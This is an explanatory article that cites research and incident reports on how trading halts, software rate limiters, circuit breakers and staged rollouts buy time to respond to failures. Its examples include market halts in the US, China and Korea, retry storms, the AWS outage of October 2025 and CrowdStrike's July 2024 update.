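*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their industry advisers, gives the start times of the four American halts: 9:34 a.m. on 9 March, 9:35 a.m. on 12 March, 9:30:01 a.m. on 16 March and 12:56 p.m. on 18 March. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges went further and tested for a magnet effect. They found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Both groups represent organisations that run or use these halts, which is a reason for some caution. A larger problem is that three of the four halts started within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to act early. On 16 March, they had one second. Only the 18 March halt, which came after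 the index had been falling for about two hours, resembles the situation in Chen's model.

Markets can fall steeply even when traders have no halt to fear, as they did on the afternoon of 16 March. The index fell again in the last 35 minutes of trading and finished 12 per cent down, one point short of the second threshold. That 13 per cent threshold stops applying at 3:25 p.m., so selling to avoid a second 15-minute halt can't explain the late fall.

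### Short pauses in single shares

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 volatility interruptions on two major European trading venues. These are short breaks in which an auction replaces continuous trading after a share's price leaves its permitted range. Trading and volatility gradually declined as the price neared the limit, whereas traders rushing to avoid a break should have traded more, and more aggressively. Before interruptions triggered by a fall, prices even began to recover.

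The length of the stop probably explains much of the difference from China. A longer stop leaves more time for the price to move against somebody who can't sell. If price changes in successive minutes are independent, the typical change grows with the square root of time:

Typical change during the stop = typical five-minute change × √(length in minutes ÷ 5)

The table assumes a typical change of 1 per cent in five minutes, which would mean a very turbulent market. All the results are derived.

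| Length of the stop | Typical price change while investors can't trade |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.13% |
| 5 minutes | 1.0% |
| 15 minutes | 1.7% |
| 20 minutes | 2.0% |
| Rest of the session on 7 January 2016 (212 minutes) | 6.5% |

An investor may well accept a 1 per cent risk to avoid selling at a bad price. A 6.5 per cent risk, followed by a night of further news, is a much stronger reason to sell now. An auction also lets traders enter and change orders during the break, so they keep some control.

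Clapham found no magnet effect with either disclosed or undisclosed limits, so hiding the threshold made no visible difference in this case. In theory, hiding it should help, because traders can't rush to trade ahead of a limit they don't know. But they may have been able to estimate the hidden limits from earlier interruptions, or the breaks may have been too short to worry about.

The threshold for a rare market-wide halt is too far away on most days to affect anyone's plans, as in Chen's model. When the market does get close, many investors are facing the rule for the first time, and the news is usually alarming. Calm behaviour around thousands of routine pauses is therefore poor evidence of how people will behave before a market-wide halt.

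The European results don't settle the question for all single-share limits either. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites one study that found a magnet effect near price limits in Korean shares and another that found that prices reversed near the limits in Treasury bond futures.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared changes around trading pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq with changes in a comparison group that had no pause (a difference-in-differences method). Prices came to reflect more information during the pause, but afterwards they were more volatile and shares were harder to trade. An earlier version of the paper also reports wider bid-ask spreads.

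Hautsch and Horvath found that the rule's existence alone changed how traders behaved before a pause. This doesn't necessarily mean that traders rushed to trade, since the earlier version of their paper describes the rule as a safeguard. Their results suggest that people, or at least their programs, use the break to reassess prices, but that the break also makes trading rougher when it resumes.

Other evidence on restarts conflicts. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced later volatility, most of all for shares that seldom trade. The benefits were smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when regulators would most want them. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studied halts in E-mini futures immediately after economic announcements. After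 these halts, prices mostly overshot the level that the news justified. There was no error to correct during the halts, and they only delayed the market's response.

### Korea in 2026

South Korea would be a good place to find out whether traders get used to halts. When the country's main share index, KOSPI, falls 8 per cent below the previous close, the exchange stops trading for 20 minutes. It did so at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November 2026, for the tenth time that year according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), though that count may include halts on Kosdaq, the exchange's smaller market. By comparison, the US market-wide halt was triggered only once between 1988 and the beginning of 2020.

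Korea also has a milder rule, the sidecar, which suspends program trading for five minutes. For KOSPI shares, it starts when index futures stay at least 5 per cent above or below the previous close for at least a minute. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 KOSPI sidecars by 23 September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Sidecars continued after the tenth halt. On 23 November, one stopped program selling for the second session in a row, with the index down more than 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

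No published study appears to have tested whether Korean investors changed how they traded as halts became familiar. Counting the halts wouldn't show whether they did, because the news also kept changing. The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributed a halt on 8 June to losses in US chip shares and worries about interest rates. Later halts followed fighting between the United States and Iran, doubts about spending on AI, and the US midterm elections.

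A useful study would compare trading at the same distance from the threshold in earlier and later episodes. For example, it could test whether investors sold more in July than in June when the index was down between 6 and 8 per cent. It would also need to include days when the index fell by 6 or 7 per cent and then recovered, because studying only halts would leave out every rush to sell that didn't cause one.

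Some of the year's halts would be much more informative than others. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) gives the time of the fifth halt, and the newspaper used the same headline for the seventh and eighth. The last column is calculated from a 9 a.m. opening.

| Halt | Started at | Minutes after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth, 26 June | About 12:10 p.m. | 190 |
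| Seventh, 13 July | About 1:28 p.m. | 268 |
| Eighth, 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | 211 |
| Tenth, 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | 3 |

Investors had hours to see the threshold coming before each of the three midday halts. They had only three minutes before the November halt, so it would reveal little about a rush to trade during the session.

Experience with halts could make investors either less or more likely to sell early. Those who have seen the market reopen several times may decide that a 20-minute wait is tolerable. But they may also learn to treat a sidecar as a warning that the full halt is near, and start selling at 5 per cent down. Chen's model can't be used to test this, because its investors understand the rule perfectly from the first day. Nobody yet knows whether Korea's tenth halt gave people more or less time than its first.

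### When only one market stops

A halt in one market can push selling into another, or deprive traders elsewhere of prices they need. Both are forms of displacement. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. Exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times that day, about thirty times the daily average for 2025 (derived). The market-wide halt did not start because the S&P 500 didn't fall by the 7 per cent needed to trigger it.

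The pauses especially disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling the shares in the basket. They can't do this safely when exchanges have paused trading in many of those shares, because they can't value the basket or sell it.

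Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 shares. Trading in 30 of them is paused, and each of those could be worth up to 10 per cent less than its last price. The fund's value is then uncertain by 3 per cent (derived), and a cautious arbitrageur will want a discount of at least that much before buying. Several funds traded far below the value of their shares that morning. The pauses gave people five minutes at a time to think about each share but also removed information they needed to decide. A pause can therefore lengthen the required time as well as the available time.

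Before the stock market halts of 9, 12 and 16 March 2020, E-mini futures had already fallen to their overnight limit of 5 per cent. Anyone who wanted to sell at a lower price had to wait for the stock market to open, and the index then fell by more than 7 per cent within minutes. The bad news might have caused this even without the futures limit. The MWCB Working Group describes two changes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange made in October 2020 to align the markets better. It widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent, and it began to reopen futures ten minutes into a 15-minute stock market halt so that share traders would have five minutes to see a current price before the stock market reopened.

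China's halts also affected linked markets. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined spillovers between the country's A-share and B-share markets. They concluded that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation.

Suspending trading in one share can also protect others. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspensions in a falling market helped prevent poor trading conditions from spreading between shares, even though they might not improve trading in the suspended share. Scale may explain the difference from August 2015. A single pause keeps one alarming price from setting off sales elsewhere, but hundreds of pauses leave traders without enough prices to value anything that depends on them.

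Korea's sidecar lets futures and ordinary share trading continue but delays the program trades that carry price moves from futures into shares. Sifat and Mohamad describe calls for exchanges to coordinate their halts instead, so that sellers can't move to whichever market is open. This would reduce displacement, but investors who can't sell elsewhere during a halt have the strongest reason to sell before it begins.

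## What does a rate limiter buy in an overloaded computer system?

If a rate limiter starts before the queue gets too long, engineers have as much time to intervene as they are willing to keep turning requests away. A limiter that starts later can still end the outage but not prevent it. In the main simulation discussed here, engineers would have less than ten seconds to start the limiter in time. Client programs can also undo much of the benefit by resending requests whenever the server refuses them.

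### How a short overload becomes a lasting one

A client that gets no answer within a set time (the timeout) usually resends its request. This works well when the network has lost a message, but when the server is overloaded, the original request is still in the queue and the retry adds a second copy. The longer queue makes more requests time out, which adds more copies. Engineers call this a retry storm. It is a common type of metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the original cause has gone.

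Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a single server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. After 200 seconds, arrivals jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then return to 9.5. The queue fills to about 100 requests during the spike and is still full 600 seconds after it ends.

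The server stays busy but does almost no useful work. A queue of 100 requests takes ten seconds to clear, but clients wait only nine, so most answers arrive after the client has given up. Each request can lead to four attempts, so 9.5 new requests a second can become as many as 38 attempts a second (derived).

A server with plenty of spare capacity can still get stuck in overload. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. After ten minutes at 15 requests a second, it stayed stuck for the remaining half-hour of the simulation. Its clients retried five times, so 5 new requests could become 30 attempts (derived).

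### Finding the critical queue length

Alvaro and colleagues used two models. The more detailed one is a queue simulation that follows every request, timer and retry. It is fairly realistic, but running it for every combination of settings would take too long.

The simpler one is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. It keeps track of just two numbers, the requests in the queue and the requests waiting to be retried. With three retries and a 9-second timeout, the average change in a long queue is roughly:

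Queue growth per second = new requests + (0.75 × requests waiting to be retried ÷ 9) − 10

To fit the chain to the simulation, the researchers ran the simulation 100 times from an empty queue and 100 times from a full one, then adjusted the chain's arrival rate and timeout until its average queue matched the simulation's. The best fit had 9.43 arrivals a second and a timeout of 10.54 seconds. These values make up for details that the chain leaves out, such as the separate timer on each request, and are not corrections to the real settings.

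For each state, the chain shows whether the queue is more likely to shrink or grow. Short queues tend to shrink. Beyond a critical length, if enough retries are waiting, the queue tends to stay full. A simple estimate of that length is:

Critical length ≈ requests handled per second × timeout = 10 × 9 = 90

Alvaro and colleagues give figures between 65 and 100 for the critical queue length in different parts of their analysis. The boundary is not sharp because service times vary. With the original settings, the chain's formula gives a timeout rate for new requests of about 6 per cent when the queue holds 75, about half at 90 and 86 per cent at 100 (all derived). A queue beyond the critical length will eventually drain by chance, but that takes too long for anyone running a service to wait.

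The researchers can draw a map of these tendencies in milliseconds and calculate recovery times for this example in a few minutes, whereas a single load test on a real system can take a day or more to set up and run. But Isaacs and colleagues warn that the chain's numbers become less reliable as retries multiply, so they use it to choose which settings to simulate. They also ran their stuck example on real server software that slept instead of doing any work. The example got stuck there too, although retries made up a 20 per cent larger share of the requests than in the simulation.

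### Before and after the critical length

Engineers can work out how long they have before the queue reaches the critical length:

Available time = (critical length − present length) ÷ (arrivals per second − requests handled per second)

By standard queueing theory, the server in the example has an average of 19 requests in its queue when 9.5 arrive each second. When 20 arrive each second, the queue grows by 10 a second and reaches the critical length in about 5 to 8 seconds, depending on which of the published figures is right. If the median response time is five minutes, as in the earlier example, a person has practically no chance of acting in time.

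A limiter that lets in 10.5 requests a second would stretch this to about 140 seconds and raise the chance to about one in ten. A limit below 10 requests a second stops the queue from growing, which removes the deadline. The engineers can then spend an hour looking for the cause of the spike if they accept refused requests during that time. All these figures are derived, and they show that the limiter has to start automatically. A person can then decide what to do next.

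A limit of 8 requests a second throughout the 200-second spike would refuse 2,400 of the 4,000 requests. The server could have handled only 2,000 requests in that time, so the limiter would turn away about 400 that could have been served.

Once the queue is past the critical length, a limiter can only shorten the outage. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 requests a second after the spike, the simulated queue drained quickly. Their chain allows at most 20 requests to wait for a retry, so retries add at most 1.7 requests a second. By the formula for queue growth, 9.5 new requests a second bring the total to 11.2 and keep the queue full, while 8 bring it to 9.7 and the queue starts to shrink (derived).

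The cap of 20 makes the model small enough to solve, but a real service may not have one. If every request were attempted four times, even 8 new requests a second would become 32 attempts a second. An engineer would be wise to make the limiter count retries as well as new requests.

### What the limit costs

A rate limiter that cuts arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second refuses 16 per cent of normal traffic for as long as the limit lasts, or 900 of 5,700 requests over ten minutes. Without the limit, nearly all 5,700 would fail.

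Alvaro and colleagues measure recovery as the average time a full queue takes to shrink to less than a tenth of its maximum length. In their model, recovery is slow at the normal rate of 9.5 arrivals a second and fast at the limited rate of 8. If no client retried, the queue would take 180 seconds to fall from 100 to 10 at the normal rate and 45 seconds at the limited rate. The next table applies the same calculation to other limits. These times are all lower bounds, because retries would make recovery take longer.

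| Requests let in per second | Share of normal traffic refused | Shortest time to drain | Requests refused while it drains | Requests refused in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5% | 90 seconds | 45 | 300 |
| 8 | 16% | 45 seconds | 68 | 900 |
| 5 | 47% | 18 seconds | 81 | 2,700 |
| None | 100% | 9 seconds | 86 | 5,700 |

A strict limit does surprisingly little harm if somebody lifts it as soon as the queue has drained. Keeping it in place to give people time to investigate does a lot of harm, though, because the harm keeps growing at the full rate while they work. An operator could reasonably start with a strict limit to clear the queue and then switch to a mild one.

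Another option is to limit the queue. When Isaacs and colleagues let at most 35 requests wait instead of 150, their server recovered after the same ten-minute overload. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits about 3.5 seconds, which is less than the 5-second timeout, compared with 15 seconds at the back of a queue of 150 (derived). The short queue turns away about a third of requests during the overload and almost none in normal conditions (also derived). The larger queue here mostly holds requests whose senders will have given up by the time the server reaches them.

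### Circuit breakers in software

In software, a circuit breaker is a small program that stops one service from calling another that keeps failing. Unlike a trading halt, it usually applies to a single client, so other clients can carry on. *Circuit Breakers, Discovery, and API Gateways in Microservices* (2016) describes its three states, which follow the language of electrical wiring:

- **Closed:** requests pass through while the breaker counts failures and timeouts.
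- **Open:** the count has exceeded a threshold, so the breaker rejects requests without sending them.
- **Half-open:** after a set time, the breaker lets a few test requests through. If they succeed, it closes, and if any of them fails, it opens again.

A rate limiter keeps the server working at a level it can handle by capping traffic whether or not anything is failing, while a circuit breaker reacts to failures by stopping all of the client's traffic. In Alvaro and colleagues' example, if every client had a breaker that opened for 30 seconds, the server would clear its queue of 100 in ten seconds and then sit idle for twenty (derived). An article from the IEEE Computer Society makes the same criticism, that breakers can lengthen recovery by blocking requests the server could have handled, and adds that their all-or-nothing behaviour makes a system hard to test.

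Returning to normal can also cause trouble, because if hundreds of circuit breakers close at the same time, the server suddenly gets all its traffic back. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for AI agents' tools that avoids this by restoring a tool's traffic over several successful calls.

### Clients that try harder

Suppose 9.5 requests arrive each second and the limiter accepts 8 of them at random. A client that tries once succeeds 84 per cent of the time. If only that client retries, making up to four attempts in quick succession, it succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so its developer has a good reason to add retries. But if all the clients do this, the server receives about 21.6 attempts a second and still accepts only 8, so each client's success rate returns to 84 per cent. (These figures are derived.) The server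 now has to refuse almost 14 attempts a second, and each refusal takes some work. As in the magnet effect, a decision that is sensible for each participant makes things worse for everyone.

Very patient clients keep trying until they succeed, so the limiter only postpones their requests. After ten minutes at 8 requests a second, about 900 are waiting, ten times the critical queue length. Lifting the limit all at once could start the retry storm again, so the operator has to raise it gradually.

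Circuit breakers are even easier to undo because they normally run in the client's own code. A developer who finds that the breaker opens too often can raise its threshold or remove it.

### Backoff and retry budgets

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client doubles its waiting time after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. Most versions add randomness, called jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all retry at once. In Google's June 2025 outage, a service called Service Control restarted without randomised backoff, and the restarting tasks overloaded a database they all needed, according to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced. Google limited how fast new tasks could start, and recovery in one large region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

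How much backoff helps depends on whether the overload ends. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, studied a short overload in a second model. Their server handles 35 requests per time step, 30 new ones arrive, and clients repeat every unanswered request every four steps without ever giving up. After a small surge the system recovers, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit. They suggest a threshold for the number of unanswered requests:

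Threshold = (requests handled per step − new requests per step) × steps between retries = (35 − 30) × 4 = 20

The server can handle all the new requests and retries while fewer than 20 requests are unanswered. Above 20, it can't keep up, and the backlog grows because unanswered requests lead to more retries. The threshold rises to 40 if clients wait eight steps instead of four before retrying, or if a limiter cuts new requests from 30 to 25 (both results are derived). Backoff keeps raising the threshold as the delays grow, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that it eliminated the failure.

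Backoff is much less useful when the overload continues. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), pointed out in a blog post that new clients keep arriving and don't know that others have backed off. He concluded that only reducing the number of requests, not deferring them, solves a long overload (Brooker, 2022). *RetryGuard* (2025) likewise argues that backoff, jitter and retry budgets fail when the underlying problem persists, and proposes removing harmful retries while letting first attempts through.

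A retry budget limits how many retries a client may send. In one version, each successful request adds a tenth of a token to a bucket of limited size, and each retry uses a whole token. When most requests fail, the bucket soon empties and the retries stop. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) simulated 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. It compared four policies: no retries, three retries, a retry budget, and a circuit breaker that blocked only retries.

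Three retries gave the highest success rate but up to four times the traffic. The retry budget worked almost as well when failures were rare and added much less traffic when they were common. The circuit breaker added no traffic at high failure rates, but it tripped at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated the rate from only its own few requests.

Brooker then divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With more clients, the breakers tripped too early, and the system behaved almost as if nobody retried. With retry budgets, each client started with a full bucket and sent too few requests to empty it, so the system moved towards three retries for everyone. A service with thousands of small clients therefore still needs a limiter of its own. The simulated service failed at the same rate however busy it was, so the experiment compares the extra traffic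 but can't show whether a budget prevents a retry storm.

### Serving new requests first

Farahbakhsh and colleagues think that engineers rely too much on refusing requests. In their model, the server often spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered, while new requests wait behind them and time out. Serving new requests first, from a separate queue, can end the failure without the extra waiting that backoff causes.

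Serving new requests before retries is a good idea if the server can tell them apart and has enough capacity for the new ones. In Alvaro and colleagues' example, new requests alone arrived at twice the server's capacity during the spike, so a limiter would still have been necessary until the spike ended. Serving new requests first could then have sped up the recovery. *Prioritizing Microservice Requests via Retries* (2026) proposes a different order, building each request's priority into the retry rules so that an overloaded service can treat important requests differently.

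Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the order of actions also mattered. Overloaded servers failed to send, on time, the regular signals that showed they were working. A management program put them to sleep and woke others, but servers took longer to wake than to go to sleep. The servers still running became overloaded and missed their signals too, and the cycle continued after the original crashes were over.

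The researchers' solution is a deliberate slowdown of one command. The program waits before putting a server to sleep:

Delay before sleep > time to wake a server + time allowed for a missed signal

As an invented example, if waking a server takes 60 seconds and the program allows 10 seconds for a signal, the program has to wait more than 70 seconds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this rule restores enough working servers once the crashes stop, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough servers are awake. The rule works without human decisions or refused requests, but overloaded servers stay in service a little longer.

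### Throttling during Amazon's October 2025 outage

A large outage at Amazon Web Services on 19 and 20 October 2025 unfolded in a similar way to the simulations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a software error that removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Engineers identified the source in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

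By then the original cause was gone, but a system that manages Amazon's physical servers didn't recover. It had to renew its connection, called a lease, with a very large number of machines. The renewals took so long that they timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. The recovery itself created the extra work. *When the Cure Is Worse than the Disease*, by Porter and Charapko, describes the same danger in a global messaging system.

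| Time on 20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Database addresses restored; lease renewals begin and then stall |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting selected machines |
| 5:28 a.m. | All leases restored; some customers can start new virtual machines |
| 10:36 a.m. | A backlog in the network system clears |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the limits |
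| 1:50 p.m. | Full recovery of the virtual machine service |

The system was stuck for 1 hour 49 minutes before the engineers limited its work, and it recovered 1 hour 14 minutes after that (calculated from the timeline). They had no established procedure for this failure and tried several other remedies first. They limited work and restarted machines at the same time, so the timeline doesn't show how much each contributed to the recovery. Restarting cleared the queues, which in Alvaro and colleagues' example would remove the 100 waiting requests immediately.

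The limits also did harm. Customers could start some new virtual machines from 5:28 a.m., but the limits still caused many of their requests to fail. Engineers took almost two and a half hours to remove the limits completely. AWS reduced the harm in its Lambda service, which runs small programs on demand, by delaying background jobs so that requests from waiting users could go first.

AWS now plans to limit incoming work in its network system based on queue length, so the limiter could start while engineers are still diagnosing the problem. It also plans to cap how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. During the outage, faulty checks repeatedly took healthy equipment out of service until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., 2 hours 44 minutes (derived) after monitoring detected the problem.

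## What does releasing a change in stages buy?

Releasing a change to a few users first gives engineers the most time to respond to faults that appear immediately, because they can withdraw the change before most users have it. Faults with subtle effects take longer to detect when few users have the change, and some faults appear only after the last stage.

### Small stages and slow evidence

Suppose 70 per cent of visits to a shopping app end in an order, and a new version lowers this to 66.45 per cent. Engineers give the new version to a random group of users and compare it with an equally large group on the old one. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, give a formula for the number of visits this comparison needs. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting the fault and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it simplifies to:

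Visits needed in each group ≈ 16.9 × (variance in the old group + variance in the new group) ÷ (difference between the groups)²

In this example, the answer is about 5,800 visits. The table assumes that the app has 100,000 visits a day, spread evenly, and that the harm becomes unacceptable once the faulty version has served 10,000 visits. All the times come from these invented inputs.

| Share of users with the new version | Time to detect the fault | Time then left to act |
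|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8 days | 101 hours |
| 5% | 28 hours | 20 hours |
| 20% | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| 50% | 2.8 hours | 2 hours |

A smaller stage slows the harm after the warning but does not reduce the harm before it, because the faulty version receives about 5,800 visits before the test detects it, whatever the size of the stage. Starting with 1 per cent of users instead of 50 gives people about 99 more hours to respond.

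Larger faults can be detected with much less evidence. If the new version cut orders to 60 per cent of visits, the test would need only about 760 visits, or 18 hours at the 1 per cent stage (derived). If the new version crashed whenever somebody opened it, a handful of visits would be enough. In that case, nearly all the harm would happen while people were responding, which is when a small stage helps most.

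### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update for Windows computers without staging the release. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected devices, many of which crashed and restarted repeatedly.

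The update used a 21st data field, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The next time certain programs on the computer communicated with each other, the software tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed. A small first stage would therefore probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the same machines and taken just as long to react, about 85,000 would have crashed (derived). A first stage of two hours would have given it enough time to react before the next. Withdrawing the update protected only computers that hadn't yet received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows software was back online on 29 July, ten days after the update.

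CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It exempted this type of update because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. The July update gathered data on possible attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. A delay is harder to justify for an update that blocks an attack already under way. CrowdStrike now releases both types in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

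### Deciding when to widen the release

Zhao and colleagues at the ride-hailing company Uber wanted a program to make these decisions for subtler faults. Their system compares the two groups every hour. An ordinary statistical test is reliable only if engineers run it once, because each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhao's team therefore used a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence so that it can run continuously. They also corrected for repeat users, whose visits aren't independent.

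A separate rule decides how many users get the feature next:

- **Time-based:** the share rises on a fixed timetable. The slow version used 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent, and the fast one used 10 per cent in the second stage.
- **Power-based:** the program chooses the number of users needed to detect a fault of a given size.
- **Risk-based:** the program exposes as many users as it can while keeping the estimated chance of losing more than a set amount below 10 per cent.

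The researchers tested the schedules on artificial data and on records from a real release of a working feature. They added an artificial fault averaging 5 per cent to half the tests of each, so no customer received a faulty feature. Each figure comes from 200 simulated releases, with results for the artificial data given first.

| Schedule | Hours to release a sound feature fully | Hours to detect a faulty one | Faulty releases that exceeded the loss tolerance |
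|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 61 / 67 | 63 / 58 | 5% / 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 57 / 63 | 55 / 52 | 9% / 22% |
| Power-based | 52 / 60 | 57 / 54 | 7% / 14% |
| Risk-based | 47 / 52 | 52 / 44 | 10% / 12% |

On the artificial data, the risk-based schedule was faster than the slow timetable in both respects but exceeded the loss tolerance twice as often. It detected faults sooner because it exposed more people, reaching about 18 per cent of users in the second stage instead of 5. On the real records, it was still faster, and the slow timetable was no longer safer.

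The average loss from a faulty feature hardly differed between schedules on the artificial data, ranging from 132 to 137 units, as the visit formula implies, since each schedule had to collect roughly the same amount of evidence. The program withdrew a faulty feature as soon as it detected the fault. If a person had made that decision, losses would have continued until they acted. None of the schedules released the feature to everyone at once, so the study compares ways of staging and can't show how much time staging itself gained.

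Some faults are much quicker to find. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe two faulty versions of Netflix's software. Their continuous test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds and a playback failure after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. The new test compares the whole range of start times, so it can also catch a version that leaves the average unchanged but makes a few viewers wait much longer.

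### Delivery time against downtime

A team can also reduce downtime by testing for longer before any user receives the change. Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this choice with 50 testers, a trial stage of 1,000 users and a full release to 10,000. They assumed that defects surface 20 times as fast in the trial stage as in testing, and 200 times as fast after full release, because more people are using the software. Each failure sends the software back to the developers and adds to the downtime:

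Downtime added = time to fix the defect × share of users with the change

With a repair time of 10 units, a defect adds 1 unit of downtime in the trial stage and 10 after full release. Defects found in testing add none. The researchers replayed a record of 136 defects that testers found over about 25 hours. If all of them had surfaced in the trial stage, they would have caused 136 units of downtime, compared with 1,360 after full release (derived).

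The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. At each point, the program chose whether to stay in the current stage or move on, and it was penalized for delay and downtime. In principle, such a program should keep testing while defects are turning up quickly and move on once they become rare.

Compared with the best fixed waiting times, the learned policy had on average about 2.8 times as much downtime for the same delivery time, and took about 2.7 times as long to deliver for the same downtime. It was competitive only when fast delivery was the priority. The comparison is harsh, because the researchers picked the best waits with hindsight from about 10,000 combinations, while the policy had to learn as it went. A real team wouldn't know the best waits in advance either. Still, the result gives no reason to replace sensible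 fixed waits with the learned policy.

The model represents the people who respond as a fixed repair time, so it can't show what happens when they are slow. It also leaves out false alarms, which are a large part of the burden in practice.

### False halts at Meta

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every change to the company's software and settings as it spreads. After each stage, the system compares machines that have the change with similar machines that don't. If a check fails, most releases go back to the previous version automatically, and some pause until an engineer decides. Engineers can switch off a check in the smallest stages, where too little data would make it fail at random.

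A false halt delays the changes queued behind it, and engineers stop investigating checks that often fail for no reason. Over one year, Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent, partly by letting engineers test a check on 30 days of past data before using it. If those rates were the chance of a false halt at each of five stages, the share of sound releases stopped at least once would have fallen from 48 to 13 per cent (derived).

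The lower rate alone doesn't show that releases became safer, because looser checks would also have lowered it. KL and colleagues don't report how many real faults the checks missed before and after the improvements.

### When the old version is getting worse

Staging assumes that people can safely keep using the old version while they wait. This often isn't true of machine-learning models whose data are changing. A model that predicts electricity prices, for example, becomes less accurate as the market changes, and people keep relying on it for as long as they spend checking its replacement.

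In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) simulated a staged release on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial. Their system retrained a model when its accuracy dropped, then gave the new model 20 per cent of the predictions. If the new model did well over a trial of 300 predictions, it received all the predictions for a second trial of 600, with the old model kept ready. Each trial also had to wait for the correct answers, which arrived 800 predictions late. The full cycle took about 6,390 predictions, including 3,700 for the two trials.

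The researchers then removed the trials, which also removed the system's ability to return to the old model. When each retraining counted as one wrong prediction, this change improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. On one real stream of 355,275 predictions from insect sensors, the gain was equivalent to about 11,900 correct predictions. The trials had delayed or rejected too many models that would have helped.

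The trials helped in only one stream, where the pattern reversed every 2,253 predictions, less than the length of a cycle. The trials may have kept out models that had learned a pattern just before it disappeared. They could also be more worthwhile when retraining takes a lot of resources, because the system without trials retrained more often. When retraining takes few resources and the data is changing, though, the evidence favours replacing the model at once.

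### Faults that pass every stage

Some faults appear only when enough people have the change. Suppose a database can handle 10,000 requests a second and normally receives 8,000, and a new version of an app doubles the requests from each user. When 20 per cent of users have the new version, the database receives 9,600 requests a second, which it can handle, but at 50 per cent it receives 12,000 and fails. Comparing users who have the new version with those who don't may not reveal the cause, because both groups share the database and the app slows down for everyone. Meta's system partly addresses this by also checking the other services that a change could affect.

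Engineers can look for such faults by varying the load as well as the number of users. In a test of mobile network software, *MANATEE* (2026) moved traffic to a new version over two hours, 5 percentage points every six minutes, and repeated the process at 10, 100 and 1,000 messages a second. Varying the load is useful only if the heaviest test load is close to what the system will face after full release.

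A delayed fault can get through even if it affects every user. To catch it before the next stage begins, the waiting period has to satisfy:

Waiting period > delay before the fault appears + time to detect it + time to respond

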